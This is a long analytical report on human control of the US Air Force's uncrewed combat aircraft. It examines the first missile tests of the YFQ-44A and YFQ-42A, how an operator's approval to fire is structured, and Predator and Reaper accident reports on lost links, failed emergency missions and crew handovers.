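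A human with full authority over the aircraft might not have prevented it either. An operator who gives orders such as "fly to this point" has no stick to push the nose down when it rises too fast. Even with a stick, the operator would have to see the problem on a screen and respond by radio within a few seconds. A safety pilot on the X-62A who switches off the experimental software has an ordinary F-16 to fly, but switching off a CCA's mission software leaves the autopilot flying the aircraft, and in this case the autopilot was at fault.

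Other safeguards also depend on the autopilot. Even if a CCA's fallback chooses a sensible route home after the link is lost, or a run-time monitor orders a turn away from a border in good time, the autopilot still has to carry it out. If the monitor uses the same wrong figure for weight, it will also misjudge how tightly the aircraft can turn. A separate measurement would help, such as checking during the take-off run that the aircraft accelerates as it should for its calculated weight.

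This kind of error matters more when the aircraft carries weapons. An AIM-120 weighs roughly 160 kg, and the YFQ-44A carries its missiles under the wings, so firing one from one side changes the aircraft's total weight and its left-right balance. The autopilot has to update its figures at the moment of release, and they must also be right if the missile fails to leave. There is no sign that weapons played any part in the April crash. Trevithick (2026) wrote in July, in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, that nobody outside the programme had yet seen a YFQ-42A carry one.

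Helfrich said the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. The argument is strong. With nobody aboard, the Air Force can accept the loss of a prototype, and it can fix a fault that destroyed an aircraft in the desert in April before the same fault destroys one in a war. But the crash validates the approach only for the fault it exposed. It does not show how many similar faults remain, and the Air Force ordered the aircraft into production less than four weeks after the company announced its return to flight.

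Having two types of aircraft helped, because an exercise with the YFQ-44A went ahead as planned during the same week. Airmen from the Experimental Operations Unit, who might use the aircraft in service, flew it from Edwards instead of engineers or test pilots. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* presents the exercise as a move towards earlier experiments led by operators. The main aim was to refine the procedures for deploying and supporting a CCA, so the exercise is better evidence of whether a squadron can get the aircraft into the air than of how its operators would stop an attack.

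### From inert missiles to a first shot

The U.S. Air Force built up to the YFQ-44A's first missile shot in stages. In February 2026 it announced flights with inert missiles, to check that the aircraft could carry them safely and that they were compatible with its systems. Next, engineers tested the datalink between aircraft and weapon. According to the Air Force, these tests ensured that the aircraft executed operator commands "precisely" in a simulated environment. The firing followed these tests, and the Air Force announced it in July.

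The middle stage is the most relevant to human control. Before firing a real missile, the test team checked that an order to the aircraft produced the right action at the weapon. This check should come first, because it can reveal mixed-up commands without risking a live missile launch. The Air Force doesn't say whether the commands included cancelling a shot, or whether the team tried sending them late, twice or in the wrong order.

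According to Mark Shushnar, who runs Anduril's autonomous aircraft business, the YFQ-44A took off from Edwards, and Anduril's Lattice software received a target track, a running estimate of the target's position and movement. An operator then "tasked the aircraft to engage the target", and it fired as instructed. Shushnar called this an "end-to-end, beyond-line-of-sight strike".

Shushnar's statement does not make clear whether "beyond line of sight" meant that the operator was out of direct radio range of the aircraft or that the target was over the horizon. If the operator was out of range, the approval travelled through a satellite or another relay, and the test provides some evidence about firing over a long, relayed link. If only the target was over the horizon, the operator might have been at Edwards with a direct radio link.

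The target existed only as data. An Air Force spokesperson said in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) that the missile was inert, which presumably means it had a working rocket motor but no explosive warhead. General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, said in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) that the missile "was tracking the target", but he declined to give details.

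A digital target does not reflect radar, so the missile's own seeker cannot have found it in the usual way. An AIM-120 fired at long range can fly towards its target using position updates from outside before it switches on its own radar. A missile following those updates could reasonably count as tracking a digital target. Using the same updates to send a false position over empty ground might also divert a missile after launch, though none of the officials described trying that.

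The firing shows that a human order can start a launch sequence on an uncrewed jet, and that the missile then separates safely and guides toward its target. It can't show much about whether the operator would have approved the right target, because the test team created the target and knew what it was. In combat, a track sent from outside the aircraft might belong to an airliner. If the operator and the aircraft both rely on that track, neither can independently check the other.

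### What the human approves

In its July announcement, the Air Force reserved the decision to release a weapon for a human operator but said that CCAs could run the launch sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Shushnar's account suggests how the two statements fit together. He mentions one human act, the order to engage, followed by the firing. If that order counts as the decision to release, the human made the decision and the software did everything after it. Air Data News interprets the policy in much the same way.

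The pilot of a crewed fighter flies to a good position, checks the target and presses the button, and the missile leaves almost at once. With a CCA, the operator may give the order well before the aircraft is in position. Suppose the operator approves the shot when the target is 100 km away and the two aircraft are approaching each other at a combined 500 metres per second. If the CCA waits to fire until they are 50 km apart, it launches the missile 100 seconds after the approval. A missile averaging a kilometre a second needs another 40 seconds to reach the target, which is still approaching. It therefore arrives 140 seconds after the operator's decision, and the target has flown 35 km in that time.

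Another design would require human approval twice, once to begin the attack and again just before release. The final decision would then be more recent, but a jammer could block the second approval. The Air Force's wording fits either design. Shushnar mentions only one order, though a short public statement might well have left out a second.

If one approval covers the whole sequence, its limits matter. The Air Force has not said publicly how long an approval lasts, whether the pilot can withdraw it once the sequence has started, or whether losing the link cancels it. It is also unclear what happens if the aircraft briefly loses the target and finds a similar one nearby, or whether approval to attack one target covers a second missile if the first one misses.

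Narrow enough parameters would settle most of this, but a busy pilot may accept the display's defaults. The people who choose those defaults will therefore strongly influence how specific human decisions are. It would be useful to know who they are and what they have chosen.

The service's wording has also become firmer. In February, the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* (2026) stated that a human "retains authority over weapons release decisions" throughout development and testing. That wording leaves room for others to make the decisions, since a commander can retain authority over decisions made by other people or by software. In July the service reserved the decision itself for a human operator and added that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons", without limiting this commitment to the test programme.

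The Air Force also promises that the operator keeps command and control "at all times", which is literally impossible with an aircraft that depends on radio. When the link fails, the operator has control only through having chosen beforehand what the aircraft will do. That may be good enough if the chosen behaviour is cautious, but it is a different kind of control, and a missile firing with a working link is not evidence that it works.

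### Firing from a bay, and at real targets

The YFQ-42A fired its first missile in November 2026, after the Air Force put it through a similar build-up. Rogoway quotes the service as saying that the earlier flights with inert missiles checked both the aircraft's handling and its execution of operator commands. In the YFQ-44A announcement, the Air Force said that commands were checked in a simulated environment. If the difference is more than wording, the YFQ-42A team tested the commands under more realistic conditions, in flight with an inert missile attached.

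| Aircraft | When | Missile | Target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kizilelma (Turkey) | Late 2025 | Two Gökdoğans | A real target drone, for one of the two missiles | The drone was shot down |
| MQ-28 (Australia) | December 2025 | AIM-120 | A real Phoenix jet target drone | The missile hit |
| YFQ-44A (United States) | Announced July 2026 | Inert AIM-120, from under a wing | Digital | The missile tracked the target |
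| YFQ-42A (United States) | November 2026 | AIM-120, from an internal bay | Digital | First CCA shot from an internal bay |

The YFQ-42A fired its missile over the Navy's China Lake range in California, according to *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026). Stassis (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that the target was again digital.

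An internal bay adds steps between approval and release, because the doors have to open and the missile has to drop clear. An abort during those steps must stop the release and close the doors again. A missile inside a bay also can't use its own seeker to look for the target before launch, so the aircraft has to supply all the target data it needs. The F-22 has carried missiles this way for years, but its pilot can feel or hear a door fault, whereas a remote operator relies on a sensor and a working return link.

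The YFQ-42A's weapons bay may also affect how other countries react in a crisis. A pilot who intercepts a YFQ-44A can see whether it has missiles under its wings, but can't tell whether a YFQ-42A is armed and may have to assume that it is. In war, the bay helps the YFQ-42A survive by making it harder to detect. On a peacetime patrol near a border, it could make an unarmed aircraft look more dangerous than it is.

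Unlike the American tests, the Turkish and Australian ones each ended with a missile hitting a real aircraft. A real target tests the sensors as well as the launch, and makes a miss obvious. Trevithick and Breaking Defense describe the outcomes of these shots but not who approved them, over what link or how long before launch. The hits are therefore good evidence that an uncrewed jet can shoot down another aircraft on a test range, but they provide little evidence of how firmly a human was in control.

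A digital target is sometimes better than a real one for studying human control, because the test team can change it after the operator has approved the shot. The team could turn a fighter into an airliner, split one target into two or move it across a border, then measure how long the operator takes to notice and whether the abort arrives in time. The aircraft could carry an inert missile that never leaves the rail, so the team could repeat the test dozens of times in a week. This is probably the cheapest test that would clarify what the Air Force means by human control.

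### Emerald Flag

The next large test, Emerald Flag, had begun by early December 2026, but no results were available. Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to Tyndall in Florida for the exercise, which puts CCAs alongside a larger force of crewed aircraft for the first time. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* calls it the CCAs' largest evaluation so far.

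The journey of about 1,785 miles was also a test of sorts, as most of it was away from the closed ranges where CCAs usually fly. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, think crewed chase planes must have accompanied the four aircraft. A chase pilot can warn a controller that a drone is drifting off course, which is useful if the return link has failed. The Air Force withheld the details, so it is unclear who commanded the drones on the way or whether control passed from one station to another.

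Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations for the Experimental Operations Unit, said in September that this would be the first live demonstration of a complete CCA chain, and that he expected it to be small. He wanted to find out whether pilots come to trust the aircraft, and to answer practical questions such as "Does the button I push to say 'target' work properly?" These questions were still open after both aircraft had entered production and one had fired a missile, though a button that works on a range with few aircraft may well behave differently when dozens share the network.

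Emerald Flag usually focuses on networks and command systems, and the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps eventually want to pass control of their CCAs to one another. With four drones and many possible controllers in the air, the exercise is a good opportunity to cut one drone's link during a simulated attack and see whether another station can take control before the attack continues.

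## Accident reports: link losses in which the fallback failed or never started

No published test shows what a CCA does when its link fails, but US Air Force accident boards have reconstructed some real missions on which Predators and Reapers lost their links and the flights ended in accidents. Two of the aircraft disappeared, and it is not known what their emergency missions did. On the others, the emergency mission, the fallback that should have brought the aircraft home, did not start, stopped too soon or led the aircraft into the ground.

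### How the emergency mission works

The emergency mission is a route stored on the aircraft. The pilot enters it, and the crew has to update it during the flight, since a route that starts from where the aircraft was in the morning may be useless by the afternoon. Reaper crews do the same. In May 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Defense, a pilot who had just taken over a Reaper for landing updated the route's starting point and tried to send it to the aircraft, as the checklists required.

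According to the U.S. Air Force's report on a crash in January 2016, a Predator should start its emergency mission when it loses the command link, whether the link fails or somebody deliberately cuts it off, which crews call muting. Losing only the return link does not start the emergency mission, because the aircraft still receives and follows commands.

| Command link | Return link | What a Predator should do | What the crew sees |
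|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | Obey the crew | Current pictures and data |
| Working | Lost | Obey the crew | Nothing current |
| Lost | Working | Start the emergency mission | The aircraft flying it |
| Lost | Lost | Start the emergency mission | Nothing current |

According to the U.S. Air Force, the Predator that vanished in July 2011 had an emergency mission that would have sent it to a set location to wait for its link to return, and eventually back to its launch base. The crew's checklist for a lost satellite link told them to disable and mute the command link, which keeps the aircraft on a predictable route while they look for the fault. The launch crew at the airfield can also try line-of-sight radio, which may work when the satellite link does not.

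The Predator accident reports do not give the length of link loss that starts the emergency mission, or how long the aircraft waits before going home. *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures* gives comparable figures for the Shadow, a much smaller reconnaissance drone. After 15 seconds without a link, the Shadow flies to a holding point and circles. If the link has not returned after an hour, it stops its engine and opens a parachute. Coming down by parachute is reasonable for a small drone in airspace set aside for it, but not for an aircraft carrying missiles over a town.

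Little is public about what happens to the weapons while the link is down. The accident reports describe the emergency mission as a route and do not mention whether the aircraft also makes its weapons safe. The U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN 11-2MQ-9, Volume 3*, an operating manual for the Reaper, includes guidance on unexpended ordnance (weapons the crew has not used), but this guidance may be unrelated to link loss.

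The gap matters less on a Predator than it would on a CCA. A Predator's pilot fires a Hellfire missile by squeezing a trigger on the ground, so the order can't reach the aircraft without a command link. If only the return link has failed, the order could presumably still get through, but the crew would be firing without a current picture of the target.

### March 2016: the emergency mission that ended too soon

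On 8 March 2016 a Predator crew was climbing towards a working area with a pilot who had 74 hours on the aircraft. The crew had forgotten to update their emergency mission and flew past its waypoint. As the pilot tried to correct this, a software fault froze the pilot's console, and both links failed at the same moment.

An instructor who had joined the crew unannounced told them to start with the lost-link checklist. Its first step was to disable the command link, which they could not do from the frozen console. They then turned to the console checklist, and about twelve minutes after the freeze they switched control to the sensor operator's console.

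The lever that zooms the camera on that console becomes the throttle when a pilot takes over. The lever was all the way back, at idle, and the checklist had no step for moving it. For five to seven seconds both links worked, and the display showed the aircraft heading south on its emergency mission. Then the satellite station muted the link. The instructor asked the station to restore it. The command link came back, but the return link did not.

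When the command link returned, the aircraft left its emergency mission and turned northwest to follow the heading set on the console. The crew had no new data on their screens and believed that it was still flying home. With the engine at idle, the autopilot could hold its set airspeed only by descending. The aircraft probably hit the ground about 15 minutes after the crew changed consoles.

The emergency mission was working until a sensible attempt to regain control cancelled it. A latched fallback could have kept the aircraft flying home until the crew confirmed that they could see what it was doing.

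The board's president found that the cause was the loss of the return link, with no "reasonably discernable indication" that the command link was still transmitting, combined with the idle throttle and the airspeed hold. Air Combat Command, the Air Force command responsible for the aircraft, opened its press release with the lost datalink and the crew's "misperception" of the control settings. The board's emphasis on the missing indication is more useful to a designer, because even a better-trained crew would have had to guess which of the two links had failed.

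Training made a difference. According to the U.S. Air Force, more experienced pilots knew to mute the aircraft first when a console froze, although this step was not in the checklist. The board called this "clearly a better procedure". The pilot also thought the instructor had taken over responsibility for the emergency, while the instructor thought the pilot was in complete control of it.

### February 2016: a fallback started too late

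A month earlier, on 2 February 2016, a landing crew took over a Predator that was returning early with a weak turbocharger. They lowered the landing gear and selected the landing configuration, which switches off the autopilot's protection against stalling. Eight seconds later, according to the U.S. Air Force's report, their video began to degrade.

| Time since the video began to degrade | What happened |
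|---|---|
| 20 seconds | The pilot announced that the link was lost |
| 57 seconds | The sensor operator reported that the aircraft was stalling |
| 99 seconds | After a large left rudder command, the aircraft rolled left and began to spin |
| 104 seconds | The pilot ordered the ground transmitter off, hoping to start the emergency mission |
| 108 seconds | The sensor operator confirmed that it was off |
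| 159 seconds | The aircraft hit a field |

Soon after the pilot announced the loss, the sensor operator tested the camera controls and found they still worked. This was good evidence that the command link was live and the emergency mission had not started. The pilot nevertheless kept flying with intermittent and sometimes false data. The correct response to the stall was to lower the nose or add power, but the pilot did neither.

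The crew had a checklist for losing the return link above 2,000 feet. In the board's opinion, following it would have started the emergency mission and left time to restore the link and save the aircraft. The pilot chose not to use it, fearing that the aircraft was too weak to get past a populated area on the way to its emergency orbit. The board thought the pilot was mistaken, because the aircraft had held 10,000 feet and climbed a little.

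The pilot was wrong about the engine but had identified a real weakness of stored routes. Crews plan a route on the assumption that the aircraft can fly it, and the fallback described in these reports does not choose a different one if the engine is failing. Waiting was still worse, because by the time the transmitter was off, the aircraft was already spinning and would have had to recover before it could follow the route home.

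General inexperience does not explain both accidents, since the February pilot had more than 1,100 hours on the Predator. However, each member of the February crew had spent less than six months in launch and landing work. The two crews also made opposite mistakes, the March crew by trusting an emergency mission that had ended and the February pilot by choosing not to start one that would probably have worked.

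The Reaper in the May 2017 accident also lost its return link, on final approach. Its pilot had already shut down a modem, which cut the aircraft's link to the crew that had flown the main part of the mission. A second link could have been a useful backup, but the aircraft was so close to the ground that there might not have been time to use it.

### April 2019: commands that no human gave

A working command link can also carry false commands. In April 2019 a loose washer caused such commands, and the fault logic was too limited to deal with them. A fallback that starts only when the link fails does not protect against this.

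Encryption would not help much if the fault is on the operator's side of it, because it can show that a message came from the right ground station but not that a person meant to send it. A reasonableness check might catch an order to shut down the engine in mid-flight, but it would have to let through the unusual orders that pilots give in real emergencies. These limits are a good reason to require more than one electrical signal before an armed aircraft can fire a weapon, so that a single piece of loose metal can't produce a false command to fire.

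### One fault that disables both the link and the fallback

The crew in the January 2016 accident had been flying their Predator for about an hour when several warnings appeared at once, including warnings for the ailerons, the tail and the engine computer. The altitude reading jumped around although the aircraft was flying level. Neither crew member had seen these warnings before, and the manuals had no specific procedure for them. The pilot turned back towards base and kept control for another two or three minutes before the command link failed.

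The flight data on the display froze, but the video continued. It showed the crew that the aircraft was descending and turning slightly to the right instead of flying its planned emergency mission. They disabled the command link and had the satellite station mute it, as the checklist required, but this made no difference. The aircraft was already flying an emergency mission, but towards a position and height that nobody had chosen. It hit the ground 15 to 20 minutes after the first warnings.

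General Atomics, the manufacturer, concluded that the aircraft's flight computer had probably malfunctioned and restarted at least once. The aircraft had automatically loaded its emergency mission after the trouble began, so the stored route was probably corrupted. False altitude data or repeated restarts may also have made it change pitch repeatedly. Nobody recovered the wreckage, so this explanation relies on data that reached the ground before the link failed. The board's president found that the crew had acted correctly and probably could not have saved the aircraft.

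Designers can protect a stored route in several ways. The aircraft can keep a second copy in separate memory and compare the two before using either. It can also reject a route that passes below the ground, and circle at its current height if no valid route is left. But these checks would have to run on a different computer from the one that might have corrupted the route, because a faulty computer can't be relied on to check its own output.

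In August 2017 another Predator did not attempt its emergency mission, as far as investigators could tell. It was flying at about 13,000 feet when its crew lost the ability to monitor or control it. They were still looking for the fault when radar controllers told them it had crashed. Air Force Times reports that the aircraft was flying from Incirlik Air Base and crashed in southeast Turkey.

This time the Air Force recovered the wreckage. General Atomics traced the failure to the primary control module, probably to an intermittent fault in its processor or a failed circuit board. On a Predator, this module selects the antennas and handles the engine, flight controls and navigation, so a single failure in it can both cut the link and disable the fallback.

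The U.S. Air Force and General Atomics disagreed about how the module was damaged. Maintenance staff had installed it six days earlier, after the previous one malfunctioned during routine checks. General Atomics thought the new module had probably been mishandled in shipping or storage. The board rejected this, citing the maintenance checks, the technician's statement and some 90 minutes of successful flight. The flight time is weak evidence, since an intermittent fault can easily stay hidden for 90 minutes. Both sides also had an interest in who was blamed. The fact that one module could disable so much matters more for the design of a fallback than how the module was damaged.

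A fallback also needs working sensors, because an autopilot can't follow any planned route without reliable data about the aircraft's attitude. In November 2013 a Reaper crashed into Lake Ontario after its satellite and inertial navigation systems failed and its autopilot received invalid attitude data, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *System Malfunctions Led to Reaper Crash*.

### Two Predators that vanished

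The Predator lost in July 2011 was carrying one Hellfire missile. It was circling about 20 nautical miles from the launch crew, at night and in clear weather, when the return link stopped. Within three minutes its crew had asked air traffic controllers to search for it, but it did not appear on radar. Nine minutes later the crew contacted the launch crew, who could not reach it by direct radio. The Air Force declared the aircraft lost about three hours after the link failed, when its fuel should have run out. Nobody has found the wreckage or reported finding the missile.

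General Atomics concluded that the aircraft never began its emergency mission, and that a catastrophic failure had most likely cut the link and caused a loss of control at the same time. It identified several faults within the aircraft, any one of which could have cut the link, including the failure of either of two boards in the control module and damage to the cable that powered it. The failed radar search gives this explanation some support, because it suggests the aircraft may already have been on the ground. But the investigation board did not accept any cause as proven.

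The Predator that disappeared in September 2017 left even less evidence. Both links failed about 16 hours into its mission, no more than a minute after a new crew took the controls. Inspectors found nothing wrong with the cockpit, and the data logs showed no malfunction before the loss, although the timing makes the crew change look suspicious. Radar controllers and a nearby fighter searched the last known position and the emergency route but made no definite sighting.

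The U.S. Air Force said it had too little evidence to determine what happened after the link failed. The aircraft may have crashed immediately or flown part of its emergency mission unseen. Ground logs stop when the return link fails, so they could look the same whether a circuit board failed or something hit the aircraft. A small independent beacon with its own battery might have shown what happened. On an armed aircraft, it would also help searchers find the weapons.

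Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a Reaper that kept flying on a course out of Afghan airspace after its crew lost control of it, until a crewed US aircraft brought it down in a remote area. The Air Force was fortunate to have an aircraft close enough to catch it. A cruising Reaper covers 100 km in about 16 minutes, while a jet flying at 200 metres per second takes just over eight.

### Loss of a signal and loss of human control

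The emergency mission starts when the aircraft stops receiving its command link, a condition that its designers could measure. For a human to control the aircraft, the operator must also see what it is doing and choose what it should do next, and the commands it receives must be the ones the operator chose. In February and March 2016 the crews' commands were arriving, but the crews could not see their effects. In April 2019 commands arrived that no human had chosen. Human control had broken down in all these cases, but the command link was still being received, so the condition for starting the emergency mission was not met.

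Designers could tie the fallback trigger more closely to whether a human can control the aircraft by having the ground station acknowledge the aircraft's data. Every message on the command link would confirm that the station had recently received a picture and flight data. If these confirmations stopped for a set time, the aircraft would start its fallback even if commands were still arriving. This would probably have saved the Predator in March 2016, whose return link was down for most of its last 15 minutes.

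An automatic fallback might not have been enough in February, because the return link was intermittent, so some confirmations would have got through, and the aircraft was spinning within 100 seconds. A fallback can also be dangerous close to the ground, where a sudden turn away from the runway may be worse than continuing the landing. Designers would therefore need different time limits for different phases of flight.

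Acknowledgements also have a military drawback. The aircraft would abandon its mission whenever either link failed, so an enemy would only need to jam the weaker one. An aircraft watching a road could reasonably continue for several minutes without a return link, but one about to attack should abandon its mission much sooner, because its pilot can no longer see whether the target has changed.

Suppose a CCA loses its return link just after its pilot approves an attack. If the aircraft monitors only the command link, it detects no failure, and the attack continues while the pilot looks at a frozen display. The pilot can still send an abort, which should arrive, but will get no confirmation that it worked.

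Using the Predator checklists to stop a CCA's attack would be risky, because they require the crew to cut the command link. That stops the attack if the CCA's fallback is to hold fire, but if the fallback is to finish an attack that a human has already approved, it removes the pilot's last means of stopping it. It would be safer to send the abort several times before cutting the link. An air force could assign both steps to a single button so that the pilot would not have to remember their order under pressure.

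### The link losses that ended safely

Accident reports leave out the Predators that lost their link and landed normally, and the reports on these accidents give no total for link losses across the fleet. The March 2016 board came closest, remarking that losing the return link was "such a common occurrence" that it could not count as a significant contributing factor. The board relied on witness testimony and gave no figure, but its remark suggests that crews usually coped with the loss.

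The accident reports don't show how many link losses there were in total, so they can't be used to work out how often a link loss ends in a crash. Six crashes in 100 link losses would be 6 percent, which would be alarming for an armed aircraft, but six in 10,000 would be 0.06 percent.

The reports are also a biased sample of causes. A failed control module disables the fallback along with the link, so it is likely to destroy the aircraft and lead to an investigation. Jamming leaves the flight computer intact, so a stored route should have a better chance of working after jamming than it did in January 2016 or August 2017. But an enemy who jams only the return link would create conditions much like those of February and March 2016. Those two accidents are probably the more relevant ones for a CCA at war, though no enemy caused them.

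The investigations have limits. The Air Force appointed the boards for the 2016 and 2017 accidents between ten and eighteen months afterwards, and those boards relied heavily on technical analysis by the company that had built the aircraft. The standard of proof also varied. The 2011 board needed "clear and convincing evidence" to name a cause and named none. The later boards needed only to find a cause more likely than not, but the board that investigated the September 2017 disappearance still could name no cause beyond the lost link.

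Predators are also much simpler and slower than CCAs. A CCA controlled by high-level orders may have no throttle lever for its operator to leave at idle, and its designers may have separated the computers that a Predator combined in one module. But the consequences of a mistaken belief about an aircraft grow with its speed. At its cruising speed of 84 miles an hour, a Predator covers 34 km in 15 minutes, while a jet at 200 metres per second covers 180 km and could cross a border before anyone realises that it is not flying home.

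Reapers could provide better evidence than the accident reports do, because they are still used for strikes and surveillance (Air Combat Command, *MQ-9 Reaper*, 2026). If the Air Force published how often Reapers lose each link, for how long, and whether the emergency mission then worked, outsiders could estimate how reliable such a fallback is. The figures would be most useful if they separated one-way failures from complete ones, since a Predator responds differently to each.

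## Accident reports: handovers, returning control and termination commands

On 22 August 2023 a Reaper lost its command link on a runway in Japan. Its fallback worked, and the aircraft had climbed back into the air under full power when the link returned. Control passed to a pilot whose throttle was still at idle, and the aircraft stalled and hit the runway. Crews have lost other aircraft within minutes of a routine handover, and some crashes have resulted from a command meant to make the aircraft safe.

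### How one crew hands a Reaper to another

A Reaper normally changes hands at least twice in a flight, from the launch crew to the distant mission crew and back. Accident reports describe the handover only as background, but between them they give the sequence:

1. The crews exchange information by telephone or text chat, including radio frequencies and the state of the aircraft.
2. The old crew leaves the aircraft flying steadily. Before one handover in Nevada, it was holding 8,500 feet at a set speed.
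3. The old crew works through a "losing" checklist. The new crew starts a "gaining" checklist, which includes setting up its station for that type of aircraft.
4. The new crew establishes its own link, takes control and types "ours" in the chat.
5. The old crew can keep watching but no longer has control. The new crew finishes its checklist, which includes the heading the aircraft should fly if the link fails.

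In Britain, the commander who accepts a Protector RG-1, the Royal Air Force's newer relative of the Reaper, signs the Ministry of Defence's *Protector RG-1 Systems Handover Certificate* to certify that a verbal brief covered the aircraft's condition, configuration and recorded faults. The signature makes it clear who is responsible for the aircraft, but it does not ensure that the new commander's throttle is in the right position.

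During a handover, both crews can also focus so much on the transfer that they neglect to fly the aircraft. In October 2009, a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile crashed in the Afghan mountains while a pilot in the war zone was handing control to a pilot in the United States. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that investigators blamed "channelized attention" by both operators.

### A new crew brings its own settings

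On 24 November 2015 a Reaper's generator failed when the aircraft was 80 minutes from its own launch crew and 20 minutes from another, so the crew flying it arranged for the nearer launch crew to land it. They handed it over at 14,000 feet, 77 minutes after the first warning, with enough battery left to land. According to the U.S. Air Force, the new crew typed "ours", and the previous crew immediately saw the word "beta" on their display. The propeller had gone into reverse thrust, a setting for slowing down on the ground.

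The aircraft slowed to about 75 knots, stalled and lost its link. The new crew typed "take it back", but for almost a minute neither crew had control, and the aircraft fell about 8,000 feet. When the original crew regained control by satellite, all three flight control units had failed. An instructor steered the aircraft into unpopulated ground. The new crew then wrote in the chat that "all of our detent calibrations were set wrong". Their throttle was not calibrated for a Reaper, possibly because a pin was still in the position for a Predator.

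The word "ours" confirmed that the new crew had a link, but nobody had checked what it would transmit. A lock that prevents reverse thrust in flight would probably have saved this aircraft. A more general protection is to have the new station show how its settings differ from the aircraft's before it takes over, and block the handover while a large difference remains.

Even a correctly calibrated station can send a command its crew did not intend. On 7 June 2016 a crew took over a Reaper above the Nevada range. The aircraft was at 8,500 feet, but a menu in their station stored a minimum altitude of 9,000 feet. About a minute later the crew changed one value in that menu, the heading the aircraft would fly if it lost its link. The U.S. Air Force found that this sent every value in the menu to the aircraft, which began to climb to 9,000 feet.

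The pilot mistook the climb for a malfunction and selected the landing configuration, which switched off automatic speed and height control and stall protection. He worked out the real cause within ten seconds, but then reduced power to 6 percent and went back to the handover checklist with the nose still pointing up. The aircraft stalled and hit the ground two minutes and 36 seconds after the handover. The launch crew could see what was happening but had no control of the aircraft.

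The crew was experienced. The pilot had 767 hours on the Reaper, most of them as an instructor, and the sensor operator had over 2,400. The board reasonably blamed the pilot for putting the checklist ahead of flying the aircraft. But the checklist required him to change a menu that also changed the aircraft's height, and the crews were not required to discuss minimum altitudes beforehand.

A CCA's controller will have more consequential settings to pass on. If an F-22 pilot takes over a CCA and changes its patrol height, the tablet should not also replace the area in which the aircraft may attack. There is no public sign that CCA tablets have this fault, but it is easy to build in because sending a whole menu of settings is simpler than sending only the one that changed.

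### Kanoya, 22 August 2023

The Reaper at Kanoya Air Base had been having link problems for weeks, and according to the U.S. Air Force, the crew had seen them daily during their deployment. A cable to one of the aircraft's antennas was damaged, so the crew had to use an antenna arrangement poorly suited to landing. The ground antenna was out of alignment and its fibre-optic connection had degraded.

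The launch crew took control 16 minutes before touchdown. The pilot intended to let the aircraft land automatically, but it was too high on the approach, so he landed it by hand.

| Seconds after touchdown | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The wheels touched normally and the pilot moved the throttle to ground idle |
| 3 | The command link failed, and the aircraft set full power to go around |
| 12 | The aircraft lifted off |
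| 18 | The link returned, and the engine went to idle to match the pilot's throttle |
| 22 | The aircraft reached its greatest height and stalled |
| 29 | The pilot pushed the throttle fully forward and pulled the nose up steeply, which deepened the stall |
| 33 | The aircraft hit the runway, then veered off it |

Nobody was hurt, but the $21.5 million aircraft was a total loss.

The aircraft's lost-link software for take-off and landing is meant to get it away from the ground and people. The software sets full power, makes the aircraft climb along the runway heading to a preset height and then starts the emergency mission. At Kanoya it was doing this correctly. However, the software resets whenever the command link returns. An aircraft that was flying automatically before the failure stays automatic, but if a pilot was flying it by hand, it immediately follows the pilot's controls again,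 whatever their position. If the automatic landing had gone ahead as planned, the returning link would probably not have changed the throttle setting.

Reaper launch crews have two standard ways to prevent this. The pilot can push the throttle forward and raise the nose, so the controls match what the aircraft is already doing, while the sensor operator checks the settings. Or the crew can switch off the ground data terminal (the antenna and transmitter by the runway) so the link can't return until they are ready. Crews discuss both before every departure and arrival.

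The Kanoya crew had 15 seconds to do one of them. Their cues were a loud beep, a red warning and a camera picture that changed from daylight to infrared. The cockpit recording suggests they realised the aircraft was going around but did not realise the lost-link software was flying it. The board's president named the loss of the link and the crew's failure to carry out and check the go-around procedure as the two causes. The rule that returned control to a throttle set at idle is not listed as a cause or contributing factor.

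The pilot had more than 1,500 hours on the Reaper, was qualified to instruct and knew that switching off the terminal was an option. A procedure that such a pilot can forget is weak protection, especially when it requires moving a lever that has no effect at the time. During the outage, the pilot could not tell from the aircraft's behaviour that the throttle was in a dangerous position.

### The same fault eight years earlier

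On 28 April 2015 a U.S. Air Force Predator was accelerating for take-off when its command link failed at just over 40 knots. If the link fails above 40 knots, the aircraft's software continues the take-off by itself, at full power and on the runway heading. The Air Force found that the ground transmitter was producing less than 1 percent of its proper power. The crew had also left the transmitter on its default frequency, which was the same as, or very close to, those of two other transmitters nearby.

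The pilot was applying right rudder because the aircraft had been drifting left, and he applied more when the aircraft did not respond. He recognised the link failure within about two seconds and called for the transmitter to be switched off. The sensor operator did not move. The pilot repeated the call, told the sensor operator to get up, and called a third time.

In the about eight seconds between the failure and the switch, the link came back briefly and transmitted commands for idle throttle and large right rudder. The aircraft swerved, lost the link again and ran off the runway while still carrying out the takeoff.

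This procedure was a single action, so simple that crews must do it from memory. It was done slowly because a different person is responsible for it in each kind of station. In a distant mission crew, the pilot cuts the link from a menu, but in a launch crew, the sensor operator stands up and turns off a switch. This sensor operator had spent 97 percent of about 930 flying hours in mission crews and was launching an aircraft unsupervised for the first time. An air force that lets F-22 pilots, F-35 pilots and ground operators take turns controlling a CCA should give them all the same abort control, used in the same way.

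### Making the pilot take control

The most direct remedy is a latched fallback, which stays active until the pilot presses a button to take control. With one, the Reaper at Kanoya would have kept climbing while the crew worked out what had happened. A latched fallback would also have helped the Predator crew in March 2016.

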